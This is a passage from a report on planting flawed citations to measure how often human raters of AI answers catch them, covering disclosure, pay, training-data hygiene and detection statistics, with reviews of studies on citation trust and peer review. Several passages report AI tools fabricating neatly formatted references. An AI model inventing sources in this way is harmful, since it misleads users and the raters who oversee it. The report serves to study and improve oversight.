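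| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones somewhat better than the instructed questions did, with a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 7. With 45 people in each group and seven questions each, that difference could be chance. One of the instructed questions, as printed in the paper, told people to select a reply that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, though the task was to choose the safer reply. A careful annotator could fail it by following the main instructions. The experiment also had no group that worked without gold questions, so it can't show whether they make people try harder.

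### Assigning items and keeping them hidden

For each original answer, the evaluator randomly chooses which raters see the flawed version and which see the clean control. No rater should see both, because comparing them would expose the changed citation. If raters specialize, the evaluator should randomize separately for each subject.

The software then picks random positions for the planted items for each rater within every shift. Raters could learn to predict the tests if they came at a fixed interval, such as every fiftieth item. Placing tests in every shift also prevents the detection rate from reflecting only one part of the week, such as Monday mornings.

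When raters compare two answers, the evaluator should pair the answer containing the planted flaw with a different answer to the same question, because showing it beside its original version would reveal the flaw. The evaluator should also randomize which answer appears first, and somebody has to check the citations in the other answer.

Raters can recognize a test item even if its text shows no trace of editing. For example, they will notice if only planted items link to saved copies of the cited pages. All nine officers whom Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed said that nothing outside the image, such as a noise or a short delay, gave projected threats away. But their paper cites a 2017 ethnographic study by Bassetti, which reported that officers recognized some projected threats because the images themselves looked artificial.

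Raters can also identify planted items by talking to each other. If each ordinary answer goes to one rater but each planted item goes to thirty, two raters who discover they saw the same answer know it was a test. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Checco, Bates and Demartini on how annotators can collude to defeat gold questions, and warn that a small stock of questions makes this easier. Each planted item should therefore go to the same number of raters as an ordinary answer, and the evaluator should retire it after one round.

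Clean controls can help detect whether raters are sharing a list of known test questions. Some raters who get a listed question will see the clean version, and if they rely on the list, they will flag a sound citation. If false alarms rise on controls but not on other sound answers, that would suggest raters may be sharing a list.

### Whether raters should know

The argument for keeping planted items secret is that raters who expect a test may work differently. If an announcement makes raters open more sources for two weeks, a test run then will overstate how many they normally open. Raters who don't know about planted items also have no reason to hunt for them.

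The first argument against keeping the tests secret is that raters' pay or contracts may depend on the results, and raters can't dispute a scoring mistake in a test they don't know exists. Such mistakes will happen because some flaws are debatable. Raters may also discover the tests by accident. They may then come to suspect every odd citation, and they will have little reason to trust the developer's account of how it uses the results.

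Telling raters about the tests makes the measured catch rate less inaccurate than it seems to, provided that the testing is permanent. Raters who know that a test could come at any time also know this during their ordinary work, so the measured rate applies to that work. Liu and colleagues told their annotators that there was a check and that it looked like the other questions, and the check questions still separated the more accurate annotators from the less accurate ones.

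Overall, the case for general disclosure is stronger. Before raters accept the work, the developer can tell them that some answers are tests, what it records, and what happens after a poor result, and then ask for their consent. It can withhold which answers are tests and exactly what share they make up. Announcing the share could affect the results in ways that are hard to predict. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations about prevalence affect search differently when they come from instructions than when they come from experience.

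Each planted item misleads the people who read it, even with consent. Once the items are out of use, the evaluator should tell raters which citations were false. Otherwise someone may keep believing that an invented paper exists.

#### Pay

Checking sources takes time, and under many pay schemes it lowers a rater's hourly earnings. At £2 per answer, a rater who spends ten minutes on each earns £12 an hour, while one who skips the sources and finishes in five earns £24. If a developer penalizes missed flaws without paying for the extra minutes, raters bear the cost of careful work.

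Paying raters a bonus only for catches encourages them to flag everything, so the bonus also has to account for false alarms on clean controls. A bonus also makes it more profitable to recognize tests. Higher pay for rare flaws might help a little. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

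No one should lose their job over a few misses. A rater who catches 70% of planted flaws has about a 2.7% chance of missing the first three, so about five raters in a pool of 200 like this would miss all three. The airport practice of retraining and retesting is fairer.

### What raters learn after a miss

Airport officers learn from projected threats whether they are doing well, and Riz à Porta and colleagues value this feedback partly because it motivates the officers. But feedback can change what the test measures. In the pooled visual-search studies, people who were told after every image whether they were right became less willing to report a target as targets grew rarer, and this shift was larger than among people who got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people come to expect no target after being told many times in a row that there was none.

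Feedback in a rating queue would probably have the opposite effect. The evaluator knows the right answer only for planted items and clean controls, so half of the feedback would be about flaws. Wolfe and his colleagues tried a similar method, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback came between long stretches of rare targets without it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes it as the only one of their seven manipulations that helped people find rare targets, though it also raised false alarms. Immediate feedback might therefore make raters more alert for a while but also more suspicious of sound citations, and it would show them what a test item looks like.

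The evaluator can wait until a set of items is out of use, then show each rater the flaws they missed, with the sources, and let them challenge the scoring. It is uncertain how such delayed summaries affect later work. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given after a block of images, but they had only six estimates, all from one publication. The evaluator should report catches made before a rater's first summary separately from later ones.

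### Keeping planted items out of the reward model's data

A planted item can't stay in the training data with the rater's own verdict attached, unlike an ordinary gold question, which is a real pair of answers with a clear winner. If planted items make up 1% of the queue and raters miss 40% of the flaws, 0.4% of all ratings could train the reward model to approve citations that the evaluator spoiled on purpose.

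Each planted item should have an ordinary-looking identifier, and someone outside the rating team should keep the list of planted items. The software that prepares training data uses this list to drop every record connected with a test, including comparisons, written comments and answers edited by raters. It should also drop the clean controls, since keeping them would skew the data toward well-cited answers.

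The developer has to remove the planted items from the data before any training. If it updates the reward model every night, a cleanup at the end of the month comes too late. Before each run, someone should also search the data for the text of the planted items to confirm that none remain, because an answer can lose its identifier when software copies or merges records.

Planted items can still affect training indirectly. If the developer discards all the work of raters who fail the test, as GopherCite's team did with its opening examples, the results on those items affect which ratings are used for training. That may improve the data, but the remaining raters' detection rate no longer represents the original pool.

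The developer could also correct the labels and deliberately train the reward model on the planted flaws, much as OpenAI trained CriticGPT on inserted bugs. Those items would then no longer be a fair test of that reward model.

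## How the detection rate is calculated and what it implies

In an invented example, a queue holds 2,000 answers, each of which goes to one rater. It contains 100 planted items, 100 clean controls and 1,800 ordinary answers. The raters identify the flaw in 54 of the planted items, and they flag a citation in 8 of the clean controls and 274 of the ordinary answers. An evaluator can use these counts to estimate how often raters catch bad citations, how willing they are to flag a citation, and how many flawed answers they let through.

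### What counts as a catch

Under the strict definition, a rater catches a flaw only if they name the flawed citation and give the right reason. In the earlier example of a three-month clinic report cited for a year-long effect, "The report stops after three months" is a catch. "This report is from 2018, which is too old" doesn't count, because the rater flagged the right citation for the wrong reason.

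Under the loose definition, any low rating for the answer is a catch. The 100 planted items might divide like this:

| | Low rating | Good rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater identified the flaw | 46 | 8 | 54 |
| Rater missed the flaw | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The loose count is 60, but in 14 of those cases the rater disliked something else, such as the answer's length, and never noticed the citation. It also leaves out 8 cases in which the rater saw the bad citation and forgave it. Counting every case in which the rater noticed the bad citation gives 54, which is close to 60 only because these two differences partly cancel.

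The loose count still matters for training, because the reward model learns only from the ratings, but it must be compared with the number of low ratings on clean controls. If raters also give low ratings to 30 of the 100 clean controls, a bad citation raises the chance of a low rating by 30 percentage points, much less than either 60% or 54%. From here on, a catch means a strict one.

### The two rates and their uncertainty

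In the formulas below, D is the detection rate (here 54/100) and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean controls that raters flag (here 8/100).

With only 100 items of each kind, luck affects both rates. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For a rate p measured on n items, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The detection rate of 54% has an interval of about 44% to 63%, and the false-alarm rate of 8% has one of about 4% to 15%.

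Most textbooks give a simpler interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It gives nearly the same result for the detection rate, but it is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1, and false-alarm rates are often near 0. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that, with 100 observations, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate 95.2% of the time if that rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar one named after Jeffreys, for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they prefer a third interval that is easier to calculate and gives nearly the same answer as those two.

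If raters flag none of the 100 controls, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that they never raise a false alarm. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the textbook interval fails in the same way when an AI model gets every test question right or every one wrong.

### Separating skill from readiness to flag

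As in the visual-search studies, a low detection rate can reflect a strict criterion for flagging a citation instead of a lack of skill. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory with formulas.

The theory assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the rater. Flawed answers arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater flags an answer if the suspicion exceeds the criterion. The two measures are

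d-prime = z(D) − z(F)

c = −[z(D) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(x) converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the example, z(0.54) is 0.10 and z(0.08) is −1.41, which makes d-prime about 1.5 and c about 0.65.

D-prime measures how well raters distinguish flawed answers from sound ones. A value of 0 means they can't, and 1.5 means that flawed answers arouse 1.5 standard deviations more suspicion on average. Under the theory's assumptions, a rater with a d-prime of 1.5 who saw a flawed answer next to its clean version would pick the flawed one about 86% of the time. The criterion c measures a rater's bias toward or against flagging. It is 0 for a rater with no bias and positive for one who is reluctant to flag, as these raters are.

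Suppose the developer tries two ways of raising the detection rate to 70%:

| Raters | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 8% | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Told to flag anything doubtful | 70% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| Trained to read sources better | 70% | 8% | 1.9 | 0.44 |

The new instruction makes raters flag more citations, both flawed and sound, but leaves their skill at telling them apart unchanged. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate would wrongly suggest that their skill improved, because the difference rises from 46 to 54 points. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a study of a game meant to help people resist misinformation, warns of a similar mistake. With some choices of true and false posts, the game could seem to help purely because players had a general tendency to call posts true or false.

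The distinction also affects what the developer should do about a falling detection rate. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less ready to report faults, so training them to see better would be the wrong remedy.

D-prime measures only skill if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for flawed and sound answers. That seems doubtful for citations, since an invented source may arouse strong suspicion while a source that only partly supports its claim arouses hardly any. Evaluators can't test the assumption with yes-or-no flags, but they can if they ask raters to score their suspicion from 1 to 6 and then calculate D and F at every cutoff. If z(D) plotted against z(F) makes a straight line with a slope of 1, the spreads are equal.

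D-prime also can't be calculated if raters flag none of the controls or all of the planted items, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two remedies in simulated experiments. The better one adds 0.5 to both the catches and the false alarms, and 1 to both the number of planted items and the number of controls. It always underestimated d-prime, whereas the other remedy, which adjusts only the extreme rates, could err in either direction. With 54 catches and no false alarms, the better remedy gives a d-prime of about 2.7.

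Even when the rates aren't extreme, 100 items of each kind give only a rough estimate of skill. The 95% interval for the original raters' d-prime runs from about 1.1 to 1.9, so the trained raters in the table might be no better.

### Estimating how many flaws got through

The 274 flags on ordinary answers include false alarms and leave out the flaws that raters missed. The Rogan-Gladen correction adjusts for both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and derives it for AI models that judge other models' answers. The same algebra works for human raters.

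Let q be the share of ordinary answers with a flaw and R the share that raters flag. Raters flag a fraction D of the flawed answers and a fraction F of the sound ones, so

R = qD + (1 − q)F

and therefore

q = (R − F) / (D − F)

In the example, R is 274/1,800, or 15.2%. Subtracting the 8% false-alarm rate leaves 7.2%, and dividing by 0.54 − 0.08 gives 15.7%. About 283 of the 1,800 answers are therefore flawed:

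| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 153 | 130 | 283 |
| Sound | 121 | 1,396 | 1,517 |
| Total | 274 | 1,526 | 1,800 |

The raters missed about 130 flawed answers and wrongly flagged about 121 sound ones. Because these errors nearly canceled out, the raters flagged almost exactly as many answers as were flawed. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a smaller case of this in an AI judge, whose overall rate was only four points off because its 8 false positives partly offset its 16 false negatives.

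#### Why the estimate needs many clean controls

The estimate of 283 flawed answers is very uncertain, mainly because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. If the true rate were about 4%, the bottom of its interval, there would be about 400 flawed answers. If it were 15%, the top of the interval, there would be only about 10, because false alarms would explain nearly all the flags.

The 95% margin, including uncertainty in all three rates, is roughly 200 answers either way. Adding 300 planted items would reduce it only to about 190, but adding 300 clean controls would reduce it to about 125. Using equal numbers of the two is therefore a poor way to narrow the margin. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide known items between the two kinds to shorten the interval.

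The correction can fail badly when the set of examples is small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the false-alarm rate for one catalog was based on only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The corrected rate is negative whenever R is smaller than F. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations, so the correction could not reveal any defects either, although people had confirmed 23.

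The correction is also unstable when the detection rate D is close to the false-alarm rate F, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. In the example, an error of one percentage point in R moves the estimate by about two points. If raters caught only 20% of flaws, with the same false-alarm rate, the same error would move the estimate by about eight points.

#### Counting the same thing throughout

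All three rates must be measured on the same kind of event. *Catching One in Five* measured its judge's detection rate on patterns of failure but its flag rate on single turns of a conversation, so it treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations.

With planted citations, the strict definition can cause a similar mismatch. Nobody knows in advance which citations in ordinary answers are bad, so R counts every answer in which a rater flagged any citation. The calculation above assumes that raters never flagged the wrong citation in a planted item, or the right one for the wrong reason. If they did so in 4 planted items besides the ones they caught, the evaluator should use 58% for D in this formula but still report a detection rate of 54%. The estimate would then be 260 flawed answers.

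Ordinary answers can also have several flaws, whereas each planted item has one. A rater with an independent 54% chance of catching each flaw has a 79% chance of flagging an answer with two. If many ordinary answers have more than one flaw, the correction will overestimate how many answers are flawed. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by planting flaws in single passages and counting flags per passage.

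### The assumption shared with software testing

The estimate also assumes that raters catch natural flaws as often as planted ones. If they catch only 40% of natural flaws, replacing 0.54 with 0.40 gives about 406 flawed answers, of which raters missed about 244. The queue's counts can't be used to distinguish between the two rates, because both fit the same 274 flags.

Programmers have used the same reasoning since the 1970s, in a method called error seeding. To estimate how many bugs remain in a program, they add known bugs and count how many the testers find. They borrowed the idea from air-defense radar systems, which showed operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure their performance.

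*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a Simon Fraser University course page, gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 seeded bugs and 219 real ones. If they also found 73% of the real bugs, the program had 219/0.73 = 300 real bugs, and 81 remain. The calculation doesn't need a false-alarm rate because it starts with bugs known to be real.

Experiments have given mixed support to the assumption that seeded and natural bugs are equally hard to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test that used 17 programs written by different people to do the same job. Researchers made 408 versions of these programs, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran before failing. Seeded and natural errors both varied widely in difficulty, and the researchers concluded that the two were about equally hard to find overall.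 But errors of the same type weren't equally hard to find, so an evaluator can't plant one partially supported citation, show it to 100 raters, and treat the result as the detection rate for partial support.

In the experiment, seeding an error also occasionally corrected a natural one. A planted-citation test avoids this if it starts with answers whose citations are all sound.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, reached a different conclusion about bugs that people insert by hand. They ran thousands of random sets of automated tests on eight programs. One program had 38 real faults, and the other seven had faults that ten people had inserted and tried to make realistic. They also generated faults automatically with simple rules, such as deleting a statement or replacing a plus sign with a minus.

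The automatic faults were about as hard to detect as the real ones, but the hand-inserted faults were harder. The comparison is indirect because no program had both real and hand-inserted faults, so each kind was compared with the automatic faults instead. Still, it suggests that trying to make a flaw realistic can make it too subtle. For citations, a fixed rule such as replacing the source with the next result from the policy's own search might give a fairer level of difficulty, though nobody seems to have tested this.

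Both experiments found faults by running programs, so they provide little evidence about whether a person will notice an error while reading. If planted citation flaws are harder to catch than natural ones, the evaluator will overestimate how many flaws raters missed, and if they are easier, the evaluator will underestimate it. The evaluator should therefore report the result for several detection rates, as with 54% and 40% above.

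### Checking whether the flags are right

Researchers who test software detectors call the detection rate recall. Planted items measure recall but not precision, which is the share of flags that are right. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately for an AI system based on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas, so its results are not evidence about human raters.

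To measure recall, the team took five of their own published papers and made three altered copies of each, inserting six mistakes per copy. They ran the checker three times on each copy, and on average it found 60% of the 90 mistakes. It found 67% of the mathematical mistakes and 54% of the wrong cross-references, but each category had so few mistakes that the gap could be chance.

The team couldn't use these copies to measure how many of the checker's other flags were wrong, because a flag that matched no inserted mistake might have pointed to a real mistake already in the paper. They therefore took 60 published papers without inserted mistakes and had people examine all 316 problems that the checker reported in them. The people examining them confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The team had chosen only papers in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake, so precision could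 differ in other papers.

Across 2,500 papers, the checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83% of those are real and the checker finds 60% of all real mistakes, the true average is about 6.5. Bianchi and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they suggest their count may be conservative.

The clean controls in a planted-citation test measure false alarms, but they don't directly give the precision of flags on ordinary answers. Raters in the example flagged 62 test items, and 54 of those had the planted flaw, so precision on the test items was 87%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is that 153 of the 274 flags on ordinary answers were right, or 56%. Precision is lower on ordinary answers because more of them are sound, so raters have more chances to raise false alarms.

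The evaluator can measure precision by having experts check the 274 flags. If they confirm 153, the error-seeding formula gives 153/0.54, again 283 flawed answers, without using the false-alarm rate. The margin of error shrinks from about 200 answers to about 60. Checking the flags seems well worth the effort when the number of missed flaws matters, since each flag already identifies a particular citation.

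The result still depends on raters catching natural flaws as often as planted ones. To drop that assumption, experts have to check a random sample of ordinary answers, including those that nobody flagged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++ that combines such a sample with the flags from the whole queue:

q = share flawed in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the queue − share flagged in the sample)

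The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose experts find flaws in 34 of 200 sampled answers (17%), raters had flagged 32 of those 200 (16%), and λ is 0.4. Because raters flagged a slightly higher share of the sample than of the whole queue, the method lowers the estimate from 17% to 16.7%, or about 300 of the 1,800 answers.

### Comparing two groups of raters

Developers will often want to know whether a change, such as giving raters less time, lowers the detection rate. If the true rates are D₁ and D₂, the number of planted items needed in each condition is about

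n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [D₁(1 − D₁) + D₂(1 − D₂)] / (D₁ − D₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these values, detecting a drop from 54% to 44% takes about 390 planted items per condition. With 100 per condition, the evaluator would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

The formula treats every judgment as independent, but each rater judges many planted items, and a careful rater will catch more of them than a careless one. If each rater sees m planted items in a single condition, and any two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten items per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the required n rises from 390 to about 740.

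When many raters see the same flaw, its difficulty affects all their results. A hundred judgments of five flaws therefore give more information about those five than about bad citations in general. It is better to use many different flaws and, when comparing two conditions, to use the same flaws in both so that neither gets an easier set.

Evaluators usually resample raters to calculate an interval that allows for raters who made more than one judgment. They draw raters at random, with replacement, until the new group is as large as the original, then recalculate the detection rate from all their judgments. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled 82 papers instead of raters. In each of 10,000 rounds, it also redrew the detection and false-alarm rates before applying the Rogan-Gladen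 correction, so the final interval included the uncertainty in both rates.

### What a second rater adds

If two raters judge each answer independently and each catches 54% of flaws, both miss a flaw 0.46 × 0.46 = 21% of the time, so at least one catches it 79% of the time. The chance that at least one flags a clean answer also rises, from 8% to 15%, so somebody has to check the flags before the developer acts on them.

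Shared shortcuts reduce the benefit of adding raters, as they do for majority votes. Suppose 60% of the flaws are visible in the quoted passage, and each rater has a 90% chance of catching each of those. Nobody catches the other 40%, because no one opens the full source. One rater then catches 54% of all the flaws, two together catch 59%, and ten catch 60%. Ten fully independent raters who each caught 54% would together catch nearly all of them.

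If two raters' results are related only because some flaws are harder to catch than others, the chance that at least one of them catches a flaw is 79% minus the variance in the catch rate across flaws. Here that variance is about 19 percentage points. The evaluator can't calculate it from a single rater's detection rate, so they have to send planted items to pairs of raters and count how many flaws both miss. If both miss close to 21 in 100, a second rater helps about as much as the simple calculation predicts. If both miss close to 41, the developer would do better to change how raters check sources than to hire more raters.

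## What raters notice without assistance

In the spring of 2024, two research teams showed people AI answers with bad citations and asked how much they trusted the answers. The results show how often people look at citations without being told to, and whether a bad one changes how much they trust the answer. They don't give a detection rate, because neither team asked anyone to flag a citation.

### Random citations and trust

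In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website, which returned ChatGPT's answers, cut to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a number in brackets, and hovering over it displayed a web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 saw addresses from a Google search on the answer, and the other 87 saw addresses taken at random from earlier participants' searches.

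Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.7 with no citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, although people who compare two answers may still prefer the one with more citations.

After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations did 0.27 points worse, which leaves an increase of about 0.13 over no citations. They write in the abstract that trust increased even when citations were random, but they don't test that 0.13 against zero in the published model. Its standard error is probably around 0.1, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

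The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, though each person gave about ten. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be nearly twice as large. The benefit of relevant citations would still be significant after that correction, but the gap between relevant and random ones would not.

The figures on checking are more useful for planning a planted-citation test. Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%), and 83 of the 197 people checked at least once. The rate didn't clearly rise or fall over the ten questions. A "check" was only a mouse hover, and some may have been accidental. That might partly explain why 59 of the 101 people with five citations checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people with one, since five citation numbers take up more of the screen.

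If raters checked the sources for one answer in ten and caught every flaw in those answers, they would still catch only 10% of the flaws that aren't visible in the answer itself. Paid raters told to read the sources should do better than volunteers asking their own questions, but they can't catch such flaws more often than they check the sources either.

#### Why lower trust among checkers is only a correlation

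People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Their doubt may have come first, since participants chose when to check and had more reason to check answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues expected this, since they based the study on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Checking may also have lowered trust, perhaps because people saw an irrelevant address, or a vague or surprising answer may have caused both the doubt and the check. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to choose at random which answers people must check.

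The same problem affects a comparison in the published version of the paper, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. Average trust was 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking may have removed the benefit of having citations, or the people who checked may have been doubtful from the start.

People shown random citations also checked them less often than people shown relevant ones. This is odd, because the two kinds look identical until someone hovers over them. Perhaps people gave up after seeing a few irrelevant addresses, or the groups differed by chance.

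### Bad links in search answers

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment and preregistered its design and analysis plan. They recruited 4,927 adults to represent the US population, though only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults. Everyone read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated each on five qualities, including accuracy and believability. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

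One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another group of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. The references raised trust by 0.091 points (standard error 0.020), a small effect but unlikely to be due to chance.

Li and Aral then tested bad references within the second group. They used seven of the nine answers, because the other two already had faults. For example, Google's answer on how governments fight inflation cited an article on how they fight deflation. Each person saw three of the seven answers, chosen at random, with one bad link in each. The bad link was broken in five of the answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. The text and the other links stayed the same.

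A bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points (standard error 0.014), which is not significant. The 95% interval runs from a drop of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.01, so a bad link could have cancelled up to half the benefit of having references, but probably not all of it. A bad link also made little difference to how willing people were to share the answer with a friend.

Li and Aral say that references increase trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated. That is accurate, but the treatment was mild because most of the references in an altered answer were still good, and people had to click the right link to discover the problem.

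Few people probably opened the bad link. Those with references clicked only 0.33 more times per page than those without. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened about one link for every three answers. With four links in an answer, they would have opened the bad one about 8% of the time. The result is therefore most likely because people never saw the flaw, rather than because they saw it and didn't care.

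People spent the longest on the first answer they read, so Li and Aral checked whether a bad link there affected their trust in that answer or in later ones. They found no sign that it did.

### How researchers check an answer

Neither experiment shows what people do once they decide to check. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for half an hour on a task from their own work. The participants thought aloud and learned only afterwards that the study was about verification. The flaws occurred naturally and nobody had a complete list of them, so the study describes how people check but not how often they catch flaws.

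Some participants checked whether a source existed by searching for it in Google or Google Scholar, usually because an AI tool had invented references for them before. One participant asked for sources three times and received neatly formatted academic references that were fabricated and appeared neither on the linked page nor in Google Scholar. Participants also judged whether a source was respectable by its journal, its year or the author's other publications. To check a particular claim, they opened the source, often starting with the abstract, or searched its text for a phrase from the answer. The search failed when the AI tool had reworded the original.

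The reasons for not checking are at least as relevant to rating:

- **The answer fits what the person already knows.** Familiar authors and concepts reassured people. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One of them saw that an answer named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided that it didn't matter.
- **An earlier check succeeded.** One participant confirmed a quotation and then didn't check the next two.
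- **The source looks relevant.** Several participants found sources whose titles matched their question but which, on closer reading, didn't support what the answer implied.
- **There will be time later.** Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis.

A researcher can sensibly postpone a check, but a rater who postpones one has in effect skipped it, because raters usually don't see the answer again. Earlier successful checks also matter for planted-citation tests, because each one may make a rater less likely to check again, and a policy that usually cites well gives its raters many successful checks.

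Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of these habits is. Thinking aloud may also make people more careful than usual. Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that they could not see most of the quick decisions not to verify, because participants never mentioned them. The study therefore probably shows more checking than happens in ordinary work.

### Planted errors in peer review

Medical journals have run trials that come closer to a planted-item test, because the researchers counted the errors that people reported. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, studied 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. The team added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers.

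| Paper | Average number of major errors reported, out of nine | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

In an earlier, similar trial led by Fiona Godlee, one of the team, 420 reviewers received a paper with eight planted weaknesses. Those who replied commented on about two of them on average. These rates are close to the 27% that Saunders and colleagues reported for unassisted people looking for the deliberate flaw in a misleading summary.

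Detection rates varied widely around these averages, both between errors and between reviewers. Schroter's reviewers most often reported biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. If raters behave like these reviewers, those who approve an answer will have missed more of its flaws than those who reject it.

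Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helps. Some reviewers attended a workshop, some received a self-teaching package and the rest had no training, as described in an earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). ASAPbio, a group that promotes openness in scientific publishing, says in a summary that both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained one. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded only that training may slightly improve error detection.

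Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Since all three papers contained planted errors, the trial can't show whether the training improved reviewers' skill or just made them more willing to criticize.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain all the misses. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviews in the trial took an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 minutes without.

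Reviewers in these trials caught 30% of the planted errors. This is good evidence that experts miss most planted errors in a demanding document, but raters might catch flawed citations at a different rate. Most citation flaws are invisible until the rater opens another document, whereas a reviewer can find biased randomization by reading the paper closely. On the other hand, a rater with a short answer and instructions to check its citations knows where to look, while a reviewer has to judge everything from the statistics to the conclusions.

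### Fabricated references at AI conferences

GPTZero reported 100 probably fabricated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that such references have also appeared in peer-reviewed papers at ACL, a conference on language processing. GPTZero found more than 50 in submissions to another conference, ICLR 2026, but that count doesn't show that reviewers missed any, because submitted papers have not necessarily passed review.

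These counts also depend on software that can be badly wrong. The Decoder reports that the developers of CiteAudit, a competitor to GPTZero's citation checker, tested citation checkers on 467 fabricated and 2,889 genuine references from real papers. GPTZero's checker wrongly flagged 1,358 of the genuine references, or 47%. CiteAudit's developers had an interest in this result, but it shows why a person has to confirm each flag before counting it, as GPTZero's staff did for the NeurIPS papers.

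Fabricated citations that get published are the ones reviewers missed, so even a perfect count of them doesn't give a detection rate. If reviewers missed 100 and caught 900, the rate would be 90%, but if they missed 100 and caught 25, it would be 20%. Most of the caught ones can't be counted, because they disappeared when the paper was corrected or rejected.

ICLR could provide a better estimate, since it publishes its submissions and reviews. Someone could confirm the fabricated references in the submissions and then count how many the reviewers mentioned. This would give a detection rate for flaws that nobody planted, though only for those the software found.

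### Which checks people skip

People seem to skip the first check, looking at the source at all, more often than any other. Ding's participants didn't hover over any citation in nine out of ten answers, and Li and Aral's participants probably opened few links. When people do look, they can quickly see whether the source exists, where it appeared and whether the title fits. Comparing the source with every part of the claim takes longer, and people have less reason to do it once the source looks relevant. The flaw they miss most is therefore probably a source that supports only part of the claim, but no experiment here tested this.

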